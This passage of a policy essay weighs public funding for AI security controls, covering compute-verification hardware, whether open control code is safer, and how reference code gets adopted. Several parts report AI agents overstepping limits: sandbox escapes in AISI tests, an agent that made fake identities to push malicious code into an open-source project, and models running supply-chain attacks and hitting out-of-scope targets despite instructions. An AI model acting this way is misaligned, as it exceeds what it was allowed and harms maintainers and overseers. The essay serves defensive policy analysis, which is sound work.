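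| Software that decides whether the record complies with a rule | 14 or more |

The total is 52 to 92 person-years or more, or about $18 million to $32 million at the $350,000 a year that IFP allows for a technical employee at CAISI. This excludes equipment, test chips and the work of integrating the parts. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so $30 million would pay for a lean version of the plan.

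IFP argues that companies are unlikely to build this technology themselves, which is more convincing for some parts than for others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that existing confidential computing performs, or nearly performs, several of the functions that governance would need. Proving which version of a model is running is commercially useful, and Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that does it. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance too, because it protects their models from theft. Public money would add more if spent on an open guarantee processor and checks on training runs, which matter mainly to parties that don't trust each other.

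IFP's August report proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead jointly with industry. The report responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The consortium would decide what parties need to prove and by when, give grants, and coordinate testbeds and prizes. IFP says philanthropists could set it up alone, but thinks government involvement will probably be crucial for getting rival companies to cooperate and for deciding which claims an international agreement would need.

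IFP estimates that "barely 50 people" work in the field worldwide, and calls even that optimistic. Tom Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, counts about 15 full-time engineers and estimates that funders have spent less than £15 million so far on verification for international agreements. Milton runs Amodo and wants Britain to start a £10 million project, so he benefits if the field looks neglected. Still, Petrie and Aarne estimate that IFP's three-year programme would need 17 to 31 full-time staff, more than all the engineers Milton counts, so finding people may be harder than finding the money.

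Equipment is another bottleneck. An ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, and IFP wants AI and cloud companies to donate hardware that government, industry and non-profit teams could share.

IFP proposes a contest in which each team gets a small cluster and signs mock agreements with the others on how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest would test whether verification works against an opponent who wants to cheat, whereas DARPA's measured how well systems found flaws. IFP also proposes a pilot data centre to test whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost, with US intelligence agencies among the attackers.

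The consortium would also have to settle disagreements about the design. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* attributes the field's slow progress partly to its lack of a shared vision, and proposes a system without the flexHEG's trusted processor.

### Objections to the hardware

Hardware that can check every computation in a data centre could also give a government control over those computations. Petrie and colleagues accept that such a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that a device which only issues certificates gives states no new power to coerce, and that the system could require several states to approve any enforced rule. These replies don't address the worry about expiring licences, since whoever withholds a licence can shut down a data centre.

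SFF promises that no data would leave a chip without the owner's permission and that the devices would go only into data-centre chips. It also says the design would remove the need to track where chips are, but IFP lists location checks and rules that vary by place among the benefits. If the hardware can stop the chip, a firmware update could turn a measuring device into an enforcement device. A public funder could reduce this danger by paying only for hardware that has no physical means of stopping the chip.

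States could also attack the devices. Petrie and Aarne think national intelligence services can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, though nobody knows what it would cost per chip. Large numbers of chips help the defender, since a team that needed one day to open each enclosure would take about 55 years to open 20,000. But a software flaw could let an attacker compromise every chip at once, and researchers sometimes find serious flaws in the protected environments of ordinary processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that a substantial but narrowing gap remains between attestation for cloud customers and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access. It also reports a judgement that enforcing rules remotely through hardware is "highly speculative".

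Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that developers might tolerate a 1% to 2% increase in costs, or 5% to satisfy a regulation. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic between an H100 and its memory would use about 11% of the chip's computing power, while encrypting only its traffic to the wider network would use about 0.5%. Putting the interlock on the network card would therefore add much less to costs than putting it between the chip and its memory.

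Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a result mathematically without revealing the data behind it, might one day replace some of the hardware. IFP calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI. Researchers have reduced this expense in the past two years, and *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that real-time proofs of a frontier model's answers look increasingly plausible in the coming years. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems to solve before such methods become practical.

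Chips with secure start-up accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so adding a guarantee processor by rewriting the firmware requires the manufacturer's cooperation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build verification hardware into their designs, and that older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier AI. If a three-year public programme began in January 2027 and manufacturers waited for its prototype, chips without the hardware would remain useful for frontier AI until at least late 2033.

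A replacement network card could be ready sooner, perhaps within two to four years of starting work. But large cloud companies have their own network hardware and would have to change it. Petrie and Aarne originally wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which is no longer realistic. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments create demand by requiring these features in export rules, data-centre standards and their own purchases.

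Even if the guarantee processor were fully open, the design of the AI chip it checks would still be secret. The processor can recompute samples of the chip's work, but it may have to read them from the chip's memory through other components, and a skilled attacker might make those return false data. In the FLOP example, the count would then be wrong even though the signatures were genuine.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, proposes a way around this. Taps on the network cables would collect evidence of what the computers were doing, and auditors would analyse it in a separate environment, so no chip would need to be trusted by both sides. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* argues that a tap can be simple enough for people to inspect physically, and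 that the monitored party could watch everything the tap sends out. The taps would still pick up confidential data, so the system has to analyse it without leaking it. A public programme that funded only flexHEGs could produce an excellent prototype that depends on chip makers, while a cheaper method that works on existing data centres went unfunded.

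## Whether sharing control code makes it less secure

The flexHEG designers want an open guarantee processor, while makers of tamper-proof enclosures rely on secrecy. Both policies can be right, because only some controls keep working when everybody knows how they work.

### What attackers learn from published code

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment. Engineers now apply the same principle to most security systems, assuming that the attacker knows everything except the key. A key is short and its owner can replace it in minutes, while a design is in every copy of the product, many people know it, and replacing it takes months.

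The permission check in the earlier example meets this standard. An attacker who reads the code learns that the records service refuses any token without an actor. To get in, the attacker still needs a token signed with the authorisation server's private key, which isn't in the code. Encryption also relies on keeping the key secret.

A sandbox has no key, so its security depends on having no exploitable flaws in its boundary. Publishing the code makes flaws easier to find, for attackers and for people who want to fix them. Keeping the code secret wouldn't protect the design for long, because an agent can explore the sandbox from inside. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had worked out the institute's name and inferred a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures.

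AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes a test with 18 escape scenarios, each in a container inside a hardened virtual machine. Models often escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes, but none solved the hardest scenarios. Every successful escape used a flaw that was already public, so hiding AISI's own code would not have prevented any of them. Models have improved since that test in March. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes Trail of Bits' conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain an agent skilled at hacking.

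Publication does more damage to misuse detectors, which flag or block harmful requests. Detectors are imperfect, so some harmful requests will always get past them. Someone with a private copy of a detector can search for those requests for as long as they like, whereas someone probing a live service risks losing their account. Test questions also become less reliable once they are public, because a model may have trained on them and will then score better than it should.

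| Control | What has to stay secret | What is lost by publishing everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Signing keys | Very little |
| Encryption | Encryption keys | Very little |
| Sandbox | Nothing, if the boundary is sound | Attackers find holes sooner, and so do defenders |
| Misuse detector | The trained model and its threshold | Little, if the open part only passes requests to the detector |
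| Evaluation | Questions and answers in the private set | Little, though outsiders can't check the private results |

AISI divided its escape test this way, publishing the code and the scenarios based on known kinds of flaw and keeping a private set for its own evaluations.

CISA's *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons* reports a general consensus among security specialists that open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often get hold of tools anyway. It dates from a 2024 US consultation on open AI models, when turning a hint about a flaw into a working attack took a skilled person. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now do this from public clues. Projects usually keep a flaw secret under an embargo while they prepare a fix, and Madhavapeddy thinks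 embargoes now protect them less.

Open projects are particularly exposed after a fix appears in the public code and before users install it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to the version people download. These gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. Vendors of closed software also leak hints about the flaws they fix with every update, so keeping a control's code closed would reduce the problem but not remove it. A funder can shorten the exposure by requiring the project to release each security fix to users on the day it appears in the public code.

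### One flaw, many users

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 organisations each build their own sandbox and each build has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, while a shared sandbox would have only a 3% chance because more people review it.

| | 100 separate builds | One shared build |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of organisations exposed | 10 | 3 |
| Chance that none is exposed | About 1 in 38,000 | 97% |
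| Chance that all 100 are exposed at once | Practically zero | 3% |

On average the shared sandbox is more than three times safer, but it is also the only option with a realistic chance of exposing everyone on the same day, when there may not be enough specialists to help them all. If each victim of a simultaneous failure suffers *k* times the harm of an isolated one, the expected harm is 3*k* for the shared sandbox and 10 for the separate builds, so sharing is worse if *k* is above about 3.3. For a hospital network, *k* could be that high, since patients can't be sent to the hospital next door if it has failed too.

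Attackers also have more reason to look for a flaw that exposes 100 organisations than for one that exposes a single organisation. The 3% is not guaranteed, because a shared project that nobody reviews could easily be more likely to have a flaw than a careful private build.

But this comparison understates the risk of separate builds failing together, because it treats their flaws as independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Companies' code is even less independent, since they download the same libraries and may use the same AI models to write it. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw in a library that all 100 sandboxes use, and that each organisation's total risk is still 10%. The separate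 builds then have a 5% chance of failing together, compared with 3% for the shared sandbox.

One such library, wolfSSL, provides encryption for billions of devices. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The developers have patched the flaw, and that one patch protects everyone who installs it. If the same devices had used private code, each manufacturer would have had to find the flaws in its own code.

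Organisations can share a risk without sharing open code. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the same outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models went beyond their tests. This doesn't prove one fault caused all three. But AI companies evidently rely on a small number of suppliers, and customers can't inspect a supplier's private set-up as they can open code.

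### Weaknesses that someone plants

A government that pays for control code could also weaken it deliberately. The best-known precedent is a standard for generating random numbers, which encryption needs to make keys that nobody can guess. NIST published the standard in 2006 with four approved methods. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two constants that came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), with no explanation of how the agency had chosen them.

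In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG could also have kept a secret number that would make its output predictable. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the design may have had a second key that its users didn't hold. NIST kept the method in the standard. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and dropped it in 2014.

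The standard let developers generate their own constants, and the open-source project OpenSSL wanted to do so, but it had to use the official ones to pass US government validation. A conformance test can therefore lock in a weakness. Whoever sets a default also has a lot of power, because most users never change it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

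Openness helped outsiders find the problem about a year after publication, but nobody had to act on it, and NIST didn't do so for six more years. A funder can make such suspicions easier to settle by generating any constants through a public procedure that others can repeat, and by letting conformance tests accept alternatives. For AI controls, one default to watch is the list of parties whose signatures a permission check trusts.

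A contributor can plant a weakness too. XZ Utils is a free compression program found on most Linux systems. In 2021, when one unpaid person maintained it, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that the maintainer was too slow, and he eventually let Jia Tan publish releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor into servers.

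Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ Utils backdoor by accident while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. He reported it on 29 March 2024, when it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but not the main stable ones. Freund could trace the cause because the source was available. But nobody reviewing the project had caught the backdoor, and its discovery depended on one engineer's curiosity.

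The XZ operation took more than two years. In July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar in days, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had given agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with access to the real internet. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

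AISI later tested how often models do this in a simulation with no live targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the models may have noticed that the targets weren't real. Even so, a project can no longer assume that a stranger's patient, helpful contributions took years of human effort. Publicly funded control code would be an attractive target, and every change to it needs at least two reviewers who know each other.

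### Flaws found faster than people fix them

The argument that open code is safer assumes that someone fixes the flaws reviewers find. AI has made that assumption less reliable. The US National Vulnerability Database recorded nearly 17,500 new flaws in October 2026, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *Patchpocalypse* (2026).

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software is the best-documented case. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and 97 of the flaws had been patched, according to its own count, quoted in a message archived by Openwall (2026). Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 flaws marked as fixed by September, about 9% of the total, and 2,096 reported without a confirmed fix.

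The true share is uncertain. Garrity notes that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches while its detailed ledger listed 202. Anthropic (2026) lowered its total of reported flaws in November after finding that many were duplicates. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws critical or high in severity, but maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity works at VulnCheck, a security firm that sells a service ranking flaws and so gains from doubts about other people's rankings, but the maintainers' ratings did not come from VulnCheck.

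Counts of raw findings are even less useful. By September Claude had produced 26,153 findings, but only about a tenth had reached the ledger, because people have to check each one first. Microsoft and GitHub ran a similar search on six projects. Volný's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* reports that their system produced 9,791 possible flaws, which automatic sorting and human specialists cut to 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. The projects had repaired 55 by 15 November. Six projects are too few to prove much, but a maintainer can do more with 99 checked reports than with thousands of unchecked findings.

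Most projects have no such filter. Infosecurity Magazine found that OpenSSL's monthly reports and enquiries rose from about nine to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws to the kernel's security list. The curl project stopped taking security reports for July to give its maintainers a rest.

Well-staffed organisations have kept up much better. Arab48's *الخبراء أمام تحديات متزايدة* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that Google fixed 1,072 flaws in its Chrome browser in June, more than in the previous two years combined. Microsoft issued 1,461 security updates in October, compared with 1,247 in all of 2025. Chrome's code is mostly open, while Microsoft's main products are mostly closed, so staff seem to matter more than secrecy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New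 AI Security Plans* reports that a central monitoring service helped cut the time the British government needed to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight.

Eight days may already be too slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours. AISI had just found that two OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network that had strong defences and no planted weakness. But hurried fixes can break things. The chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, partly blames side effects of patching for some recent outages at large firms.

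A government that publishes a sandbox's code will receive ongoing vulnerability reports that it doesn't control. Unless it pays people to check and answer them, publication shows attackers where to look for weaknesses without helping users.

### What release safeguards catch, and what they cost

Several safeguards can protect shared code on its way to users. The costs below are rough guesses for a project the size of the hypothetical sandbox.

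| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed releases | Files that someone swapped or altered after publication | A dishonest person who holds the key | Hours to set up, then care of the keys |
| Reproducible builds | Code added while turning the source into a program | Flaws in the source itself | Weeks of engineering, and more when tools change |
| Independent audit | Mistakes and backdoors that specialists recognise | Anything they overlook, and every later change | £90,000 for two auditors over six weeks at £1,500 a day each |
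| Second implementation | Gaps in the specification and flaws in one team's code | Errors in the specification that both teams follow | Up to the full price of the original |

Signatures matter because attackers have targeted the sites that distribute open code. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Rewriting the Software Supply Chain, but is it Secure?* describes a criminal group that has compromised many packages on several of these sites, including PyPI, where AISI distributes its Kubernetes sandbox. But signatures did not stop the XZ backdoor, because Jia Tan signed the releases.

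A reproducible build lets independent people compile the same source and get an identical file. This check would have exposed the XZ backdoor only if they had compiled from the public repository, because part of the malicious code was in the release package but not in the repository. An inexpensive remedy is to have a machine build every release directly from the repository, without letting anyone add files.

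Audits go out of date quickly when code changes every week. AI models can do some of the checking between audits. AISI has used them to look for errors in the set-up of its research platform, and Anthropic has its unreleased models attack its sandboxes so that engineers can fix the vulnerabilities they find.

A second implementation is the only one of these safeguards that directly reduces the chance of everyone failing together. If 100 organisations are split evenly between two versions, each with an independent 3% chance of a serious flaw, three organisations are still exposed on average, but the chance that all 100 are exposed falls from 3% to 0.09%. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that the real improvement would be smaller.

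A second version is also expensive. The sandbox in the earlier example cost £1 million to build and £300,000 to maintain, and produced a gain of £500,000 in its first year. Building and maintaining a second version at the same price would turn that into a loss of £800,000. A smaller version, covering only the boundary that contains the agent, might cost £200,000 to build and £100,000 to maintain, leaving a gain of £200,000. That is reasonable for a control that hospitals or power companies depend on, but hard to justify for a tool that scores test answers.

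### Settings that the user chooses

None of these safeguards would have prevented AISI's July incident. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, so that the test would show what a real attacker could do, and had switched off the model developers' misuse filters. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The agents didn't break out of their sandbox, and AISI doesn't trace the incident to a flaw in its published code. General security monitoring detected odd traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

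AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that it has made three changes with support from the NCSC and can now resume most testing. It has tightened control over what agents can reach on the internet, it monitors tests while they run, and it has reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. AISI says more work remains.

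AISI's public sandboxing protocol already treated network access as a separate decision for each test, and the institute already used fine-grained network controls in other evaluations. It still chose a setting that proved too loose, because it had not revisited an old judgement as models improved. Other users of the toolkit face the same choice with less expertise. A reference implementation can help by blocking internet access by default and requiring the user to allow each destination individually. In AISI's later simulation, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside the test even when its instructions specified which were in scope, so written rules cannot replace network restrictions.

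## How reference code comes into use

A safe default protects only the organisations that run the code. Apollo Research adopted Inspect after its engineers tried it for three months, but few hospitals or insurers have staff who could run such a trial. Hospitals and insurers are more likely to get a control because it comes with software they already use, or because a customer, regulator or auditor asks for it.

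### Five routes

The permission check in the earlier example, which refuses any request that doesn't name both the employee and the agent, could reach a company by five routes.

| Route | Who has to act | Where it usually stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion in software people already run | The maintainers of that software | The code doesn't fit their design, or it breaks their users' programs |
| Citation in a standard or control overlay | A standards body or agency, then the organisations that follow its documents | Drafting takes years, and the final text may cite no code |
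| Government purchasing rules | The rule's author, and every official who signs a contract | Officials ignore a rule that nobody enforces |
| Legal compliance | A legislature or regulator, then companies' lawyers and engineers | The law takes effect before the technical standard exists |
| Conformance tests | Someone who writes the tests, and someone who insists on a pass | Vendors skip a test that no customer asks about |

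Inclusion requires the least work from users. If the developers of a popular database turn on the check in their next release, thousands of companies get it with an ordinary update. The developers then have to handle complaints, such as one from a company whose support agent uses its own identity to sort every customer's tickets and can no longer read any of them.

Conformance tests suit vendors that have already written their own permission check, because they can keep their code and show that it behaves like the reference code. A government can require its suppliers to pass the tests without favouring one program.

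### TCP/IP in Berkeley's Unix

TCP/IP is the set of rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. According to *BBN TCP Vax-Unix*, the designers of TCP/IP had finished the basic specification by 1979, and about half a dozen research versions could communicate with each other, but none was good enough for daily use. In 1980 the US Department of Defense adopted TCP/IP as its standard, and users of ARPANET, DARPA's research network, had to switch to it on 1 January 1983. DARPA hired the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) to write a production-quality reference implementation for the Unix operating system.

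DARPA was also paying for the operating system itself. McKusick (1999) explains in *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* that DARPA's research centres had to replace ageing computers, and that they used so many kinds of machine that they couldn't easily share software. DARPA didn't want to depend on one manufacturer, so it chose Unix as a common operating system for the centres. In April 1980 it gave the University of California, Berkeley, an 18-month contract to improve the university's version of Unix, which had already gone to nearly a hundred sites. A two-year contract worth almost five times as much followed, with half the money for Unix. A steering committee with members from DARPA, BBN, Bell Laboratories and several universities met twice a year to guide the design.

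BBN gave Berkeley an early version of its networking code. Bill Joy, who led the Berkeley project, built it into the operating system and made it faster. Berkeley released the result, 4.2BSD, in August 1983. Karels (2023), in *BSD's Role in the Early Internet*, calls it the first widely available implementation of TCP/IP.

More than 1,000 sites licensed 4.2BSD within 18 months of its release. Most companies that sold Unix computers shipped it in place of AT&T's commercial version, which had no networking and lacked Berkeley's faster file system. According to *Hooray for the sockets interface* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, installing the system took most of a day, and adding a device driver could take two or three more. People put up with this because they wanted Unix, and they got the networking code along with it.

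The release came seven months after the ARPANET deadline. The Defense Department could order the sites on its own network to switch to TCP/IP. Berkeley's code brought the protocol to universities and computer makers outside the department's authority.

BBN's finished implementation, which DARPA had commissioned as the reference, had less influence. Berkeley kept developing the early copy and never replaced it with BBN's final version. When Berkeley announced its next release in 1985, BBN complained, and the release plans stopped. Berkeley's copy had an advantage because it was part of a system that people were already installing. AT&T later added networking to its own Unix, and most vendors went back to AT&T's version. Berkeley lost its commercial lead, but TCP/IP had become a normal part of the operating system.

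### SELinux, from the NSA to Android

On an ordinary Linux system, the owner of a file decides who may open it, and a program with administrator rights can open anything. Security-Enhanced Linux, or SELinux, gives every program and file a label and enforces a central list of what programs with each label may access. The list also applies to programs with administrator rights, so an attacker who takes over one service can do only what that service's label allows.

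The US National Security Agency released SELinux as open source in December 2000. The agency could not add the code to Linux itself, because Linus Torvalds decides what goes into the kernel, the core of the system. According to Red Hat's *Brief Background and History of SELinux*, Torvalds wanted a modular approach to security and suggested a general framework instead. Developers built Linux Security Modules, a set of connection points that any security system can use, and the NSA rewrote SELinux to fit. SELinux entered the standard kernel in 2003. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, turned it on by default in 2005.

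The NSA then repeated the process for phones. According to Smalley (2014), *Security Enhancements (SE) for Android*, the agency chose Android because it was open, so anyone could use a reference implementation built on it, and because it was on a great many phones. The NSA released its code on 6 January 2012, and three days later Google invited the agency to submit it to Android. In *Security Enhanced (SE) Android*, the engineers analysed which published attacks the design would have stopped and measured how much it slowed the phone down. Such evidence gives a platform's owner a reason to accept outside code.

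Google introduced the control in stages:

| Version | SELinux on the phone |
|---|---|
| Android 4.3 (July 2013) | Logged forbidden actions but allowed them |
| Android 4.4 (October 2013) | Blocked forbidden actions by four core services |
| Android 5.0 (late 2014) | Blocked them throughout the system |

Developers used the logs from each stage to see which legitimate programs the next one would break. Samsung moved faster. It began working with the NSA in March 2012, adapted the agency's rules to its own phones, and shipped SELinux on the Galaxy S4 in April 2013. Even so, Android didn't reach full enforcement, with SELinux protecting every part of an up-to-date phone, until nearly three years after the NSA's Android release and 14 years after the first release of SELinux.

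Phone makers can alter Android. To stop them from loosening its SELinux rules, Google added SELinux checks to the Compatibility Test Suite, which a manufacturer must pass before it can ship Google's apps. Smalley describes a service that needed to read and write parts of a phone's storage directly. Giving it access to all raw storage broke a rule that every phone's policy must follow, and the software would not build, so the developers had to limit its access to the sections it used. A reference implementation can include a similar test, but it needs an organization like Google that can refuse to deal with companies that fail.

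Android's developers didn't keep the NSA's controls over how apps interact or its way to revoke app permissions. Smalley notes that Google's own mechanisms made both obsolete. SELinux stayed in use despite the damage that Dual_EC_DRBG did to trust in the NSA. Google could inspect the code and write its own rules for it.

### France's purchasing rule

Purchasing rules reach many more products at once, and France is the best-studied example. In September 2012 the prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, signed Circulaire 5608, which told government departments to consider open-source software when they bought new technology or substantially revised existing systems. The aim was to save money. *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle 2019) examines whether the circular also led people in France to write more open code, which was not its purpose.

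Nagle counted commits on GitHub from January 2009 to September 2016 and compared France with 20 other countries. He used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in France over the same period after the circular. If monthly commits had risen by 80,000 in France and by an average of 30,000 in the other countries, he would attribute the remaining 50,000 to the circular.

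Nagle estimated that the circular led to 50,000 to 57,000 extra commits a month from France, which had averaged about 20,700 a month before it. About 400 more people contributed on an average day than would have without the circular, and 67 to 245 people contributed for the first time each month. The increase was about as strong outside working hours as during them, so hobbyists as well as paid programmers seem to have responded. Assuming that each commit was a single line of code, Nagle estimated that companies would have had to pay about $20 million a year to write the extra code.

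He ran two checks. In one, he replaced the 20 countries with a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of countries whose commits had closely tracked the French figures until 2012. Real French commits then rose above the synthetic ones in most months. In the other, he used Italy, which had passed a very similar law a month before France but never enforced it. Italian contributions showed no detectable increase.

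The comparison with Italy rules out causes that the two countries shared, but not those specific to France. In 2013 France launched a national campaign to promote start-ups, and 42, a large free programming school, opened in Paris. Either could have brought new people to GitHub. Ordinary tests of statistical significance are also unreliable because only one country was subject to the rule. GitHub accounts with no stated location are a problem for this study, as they are for Blind and Schubert's.

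Nagle's wider economic results are harder to believe. He estimates that the circular added 42,000 to 90,000 technology jobs a year, which implies 48 to 102 jobs for each new contributor. He points out that GitHub records only some of the people who took up open source, but a general boom in the French technology sector is a more likely explanation for much of the job increase. He also estimates that the share of businesses using open source rose by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points a year, but this assumes that the circular increased use by increasing contributions. His direct estimate of the circular's effect on businesses' use was negative and not statistically significant.

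Nagle didn't measure what French departments bought, so the study doesn't show whether a purchasing rule gets public code into public offices. Italy is the clearer warning, because nine months after its law passed, the group responsible for explaining how to compare costs had issued no guidance, and in 2016 the agency that had promoted the law was still ignoring it.

A 2026 French directive goes further, covering operating systems, cloud services and AI platforms for about 2.5 million civil servants, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The think tank criticises the government for publishing no evidence on how the change will affect productivity. If officials record what each department replaces, researchers could measure the part of the effect that Nagle could not.

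### NIST's control overlays for AI

The most direct way to cite reference code in official US guidance would be in a control overlay. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to apply, and an overlay selects controls from it and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST began a set of AI overlays called COSAiS in August 2025 and renamed it COSIS in October 2026, after the executive order that replaced "AI" with "SI". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

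NIST (2026) proposed a layout for each entry in an outline published in January. The entry for the control "least privilege" shows whether NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-risk systems already includes it, and at which stages of a model's life it applies. The entry then adapts the control to AI, for example by applying it to models and data pipelines as well as people, so that each gets only the access it needs. An optional field holds "additional references to assist with implementation", where NIST could link to a permission check and its tests for anyone to download.

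NIST is behind schedule. It aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then in its January outline moved the first drafts to between April and June 2026. On 20 October that outline was still the newest document on the project's page. NIST intends to finish every volume in 2027 if it has the resources, and the volume on agents comes last in its planned order. A company that wants an official overlay for the agents it is deploying now will probably have to wait another year.

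NIST also says that organisations don't have to use the overlays. Digital Health Insights expects that they could still shape what federal agencies require from suppliers. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says that regulators, agencies and people suing companies could all treat a companion document, NIST's draft security profile for AI, as the benchmark for reasonable care. A company's lawyers may then insist that it follow the profile, even though it is voluntary, because ignoring it would look bad in court.

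NIST's AI consortium also has a task group that writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards on testing AI that NIST will hand to private standards bodies. Adding working code to a zero draft would let committee members find gaps like Binula's repeated agent name before they vote on the text.

### The SL5 standard for frontier models

Some controls, such as those for Security Level 5 (SL5), have only a handful of possible users. SL5 is protection strong enough to resist the best-equipped intelligence agencies. The term comes from a 2024 RAND Corporation report on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

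The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues chose that form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, and because an overlay shows only what SL5 adds. Under the additions, developers would keep the network that holds their most valuable models physically disconnected from the internet. On that network, computers with access to the weights would run only tested and signed code, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave.

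If a hypothetical model's weights take up one terabyte and the hardware caps outgoing data at one megabit a second, an attacker who has defeated every other defence still needs about 93 days to copy them.

The draft states its requirements in prose. The task force behind it is a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, whose page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists "functional prototypes" as a separate product, along with proposals for research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA. Foresight Institute's page *Lisa Thiergart* describes the group's work as writing standards, building proofs of concept and advising AI companies.

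Reference code would help with some of the requirements more than others. Engineers can already write and test a program that refuses unsigned software. Screening outside data for hidden attacks is harder, and Thiergart and colleagues call it an open research problem. Other requirements depend on chip makers. The memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, relies on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who controls that processor may get around it. Hardware changes take years, and reference code can't speed them up.

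The likely users have at least been involved. The draft thanks security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, though it notes that this doesn't mean they endorse it. The task force wants companies to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. No company has to make that decision, and each has commercial reasons to delay it while its competitors are also delaying.

Some researchers want the government more involved. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach that level. *AI Integrity* (2026) suggests that NIST and CAISI write voluntary standards for frontier developers, covering access to weights, insider threats and proof of which model is running. Voluntary standards would be quicker to agree on than mandatory ones, but developers could ignore them.

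### Singapore's toolkit and Europe's standards

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority piloted AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit, in 2022. In June 2023 it published the code and set up the AI Verify Foundation, whose first members included Google, IBM, Microsoft and Red Hat. A company runs the toolkit on its own model to test properties such as fairness and robustness, answers questions about how it manages the model, and gets a report to show customers. The foundation later added Project Moonshot, a separate tool for testing large language models.

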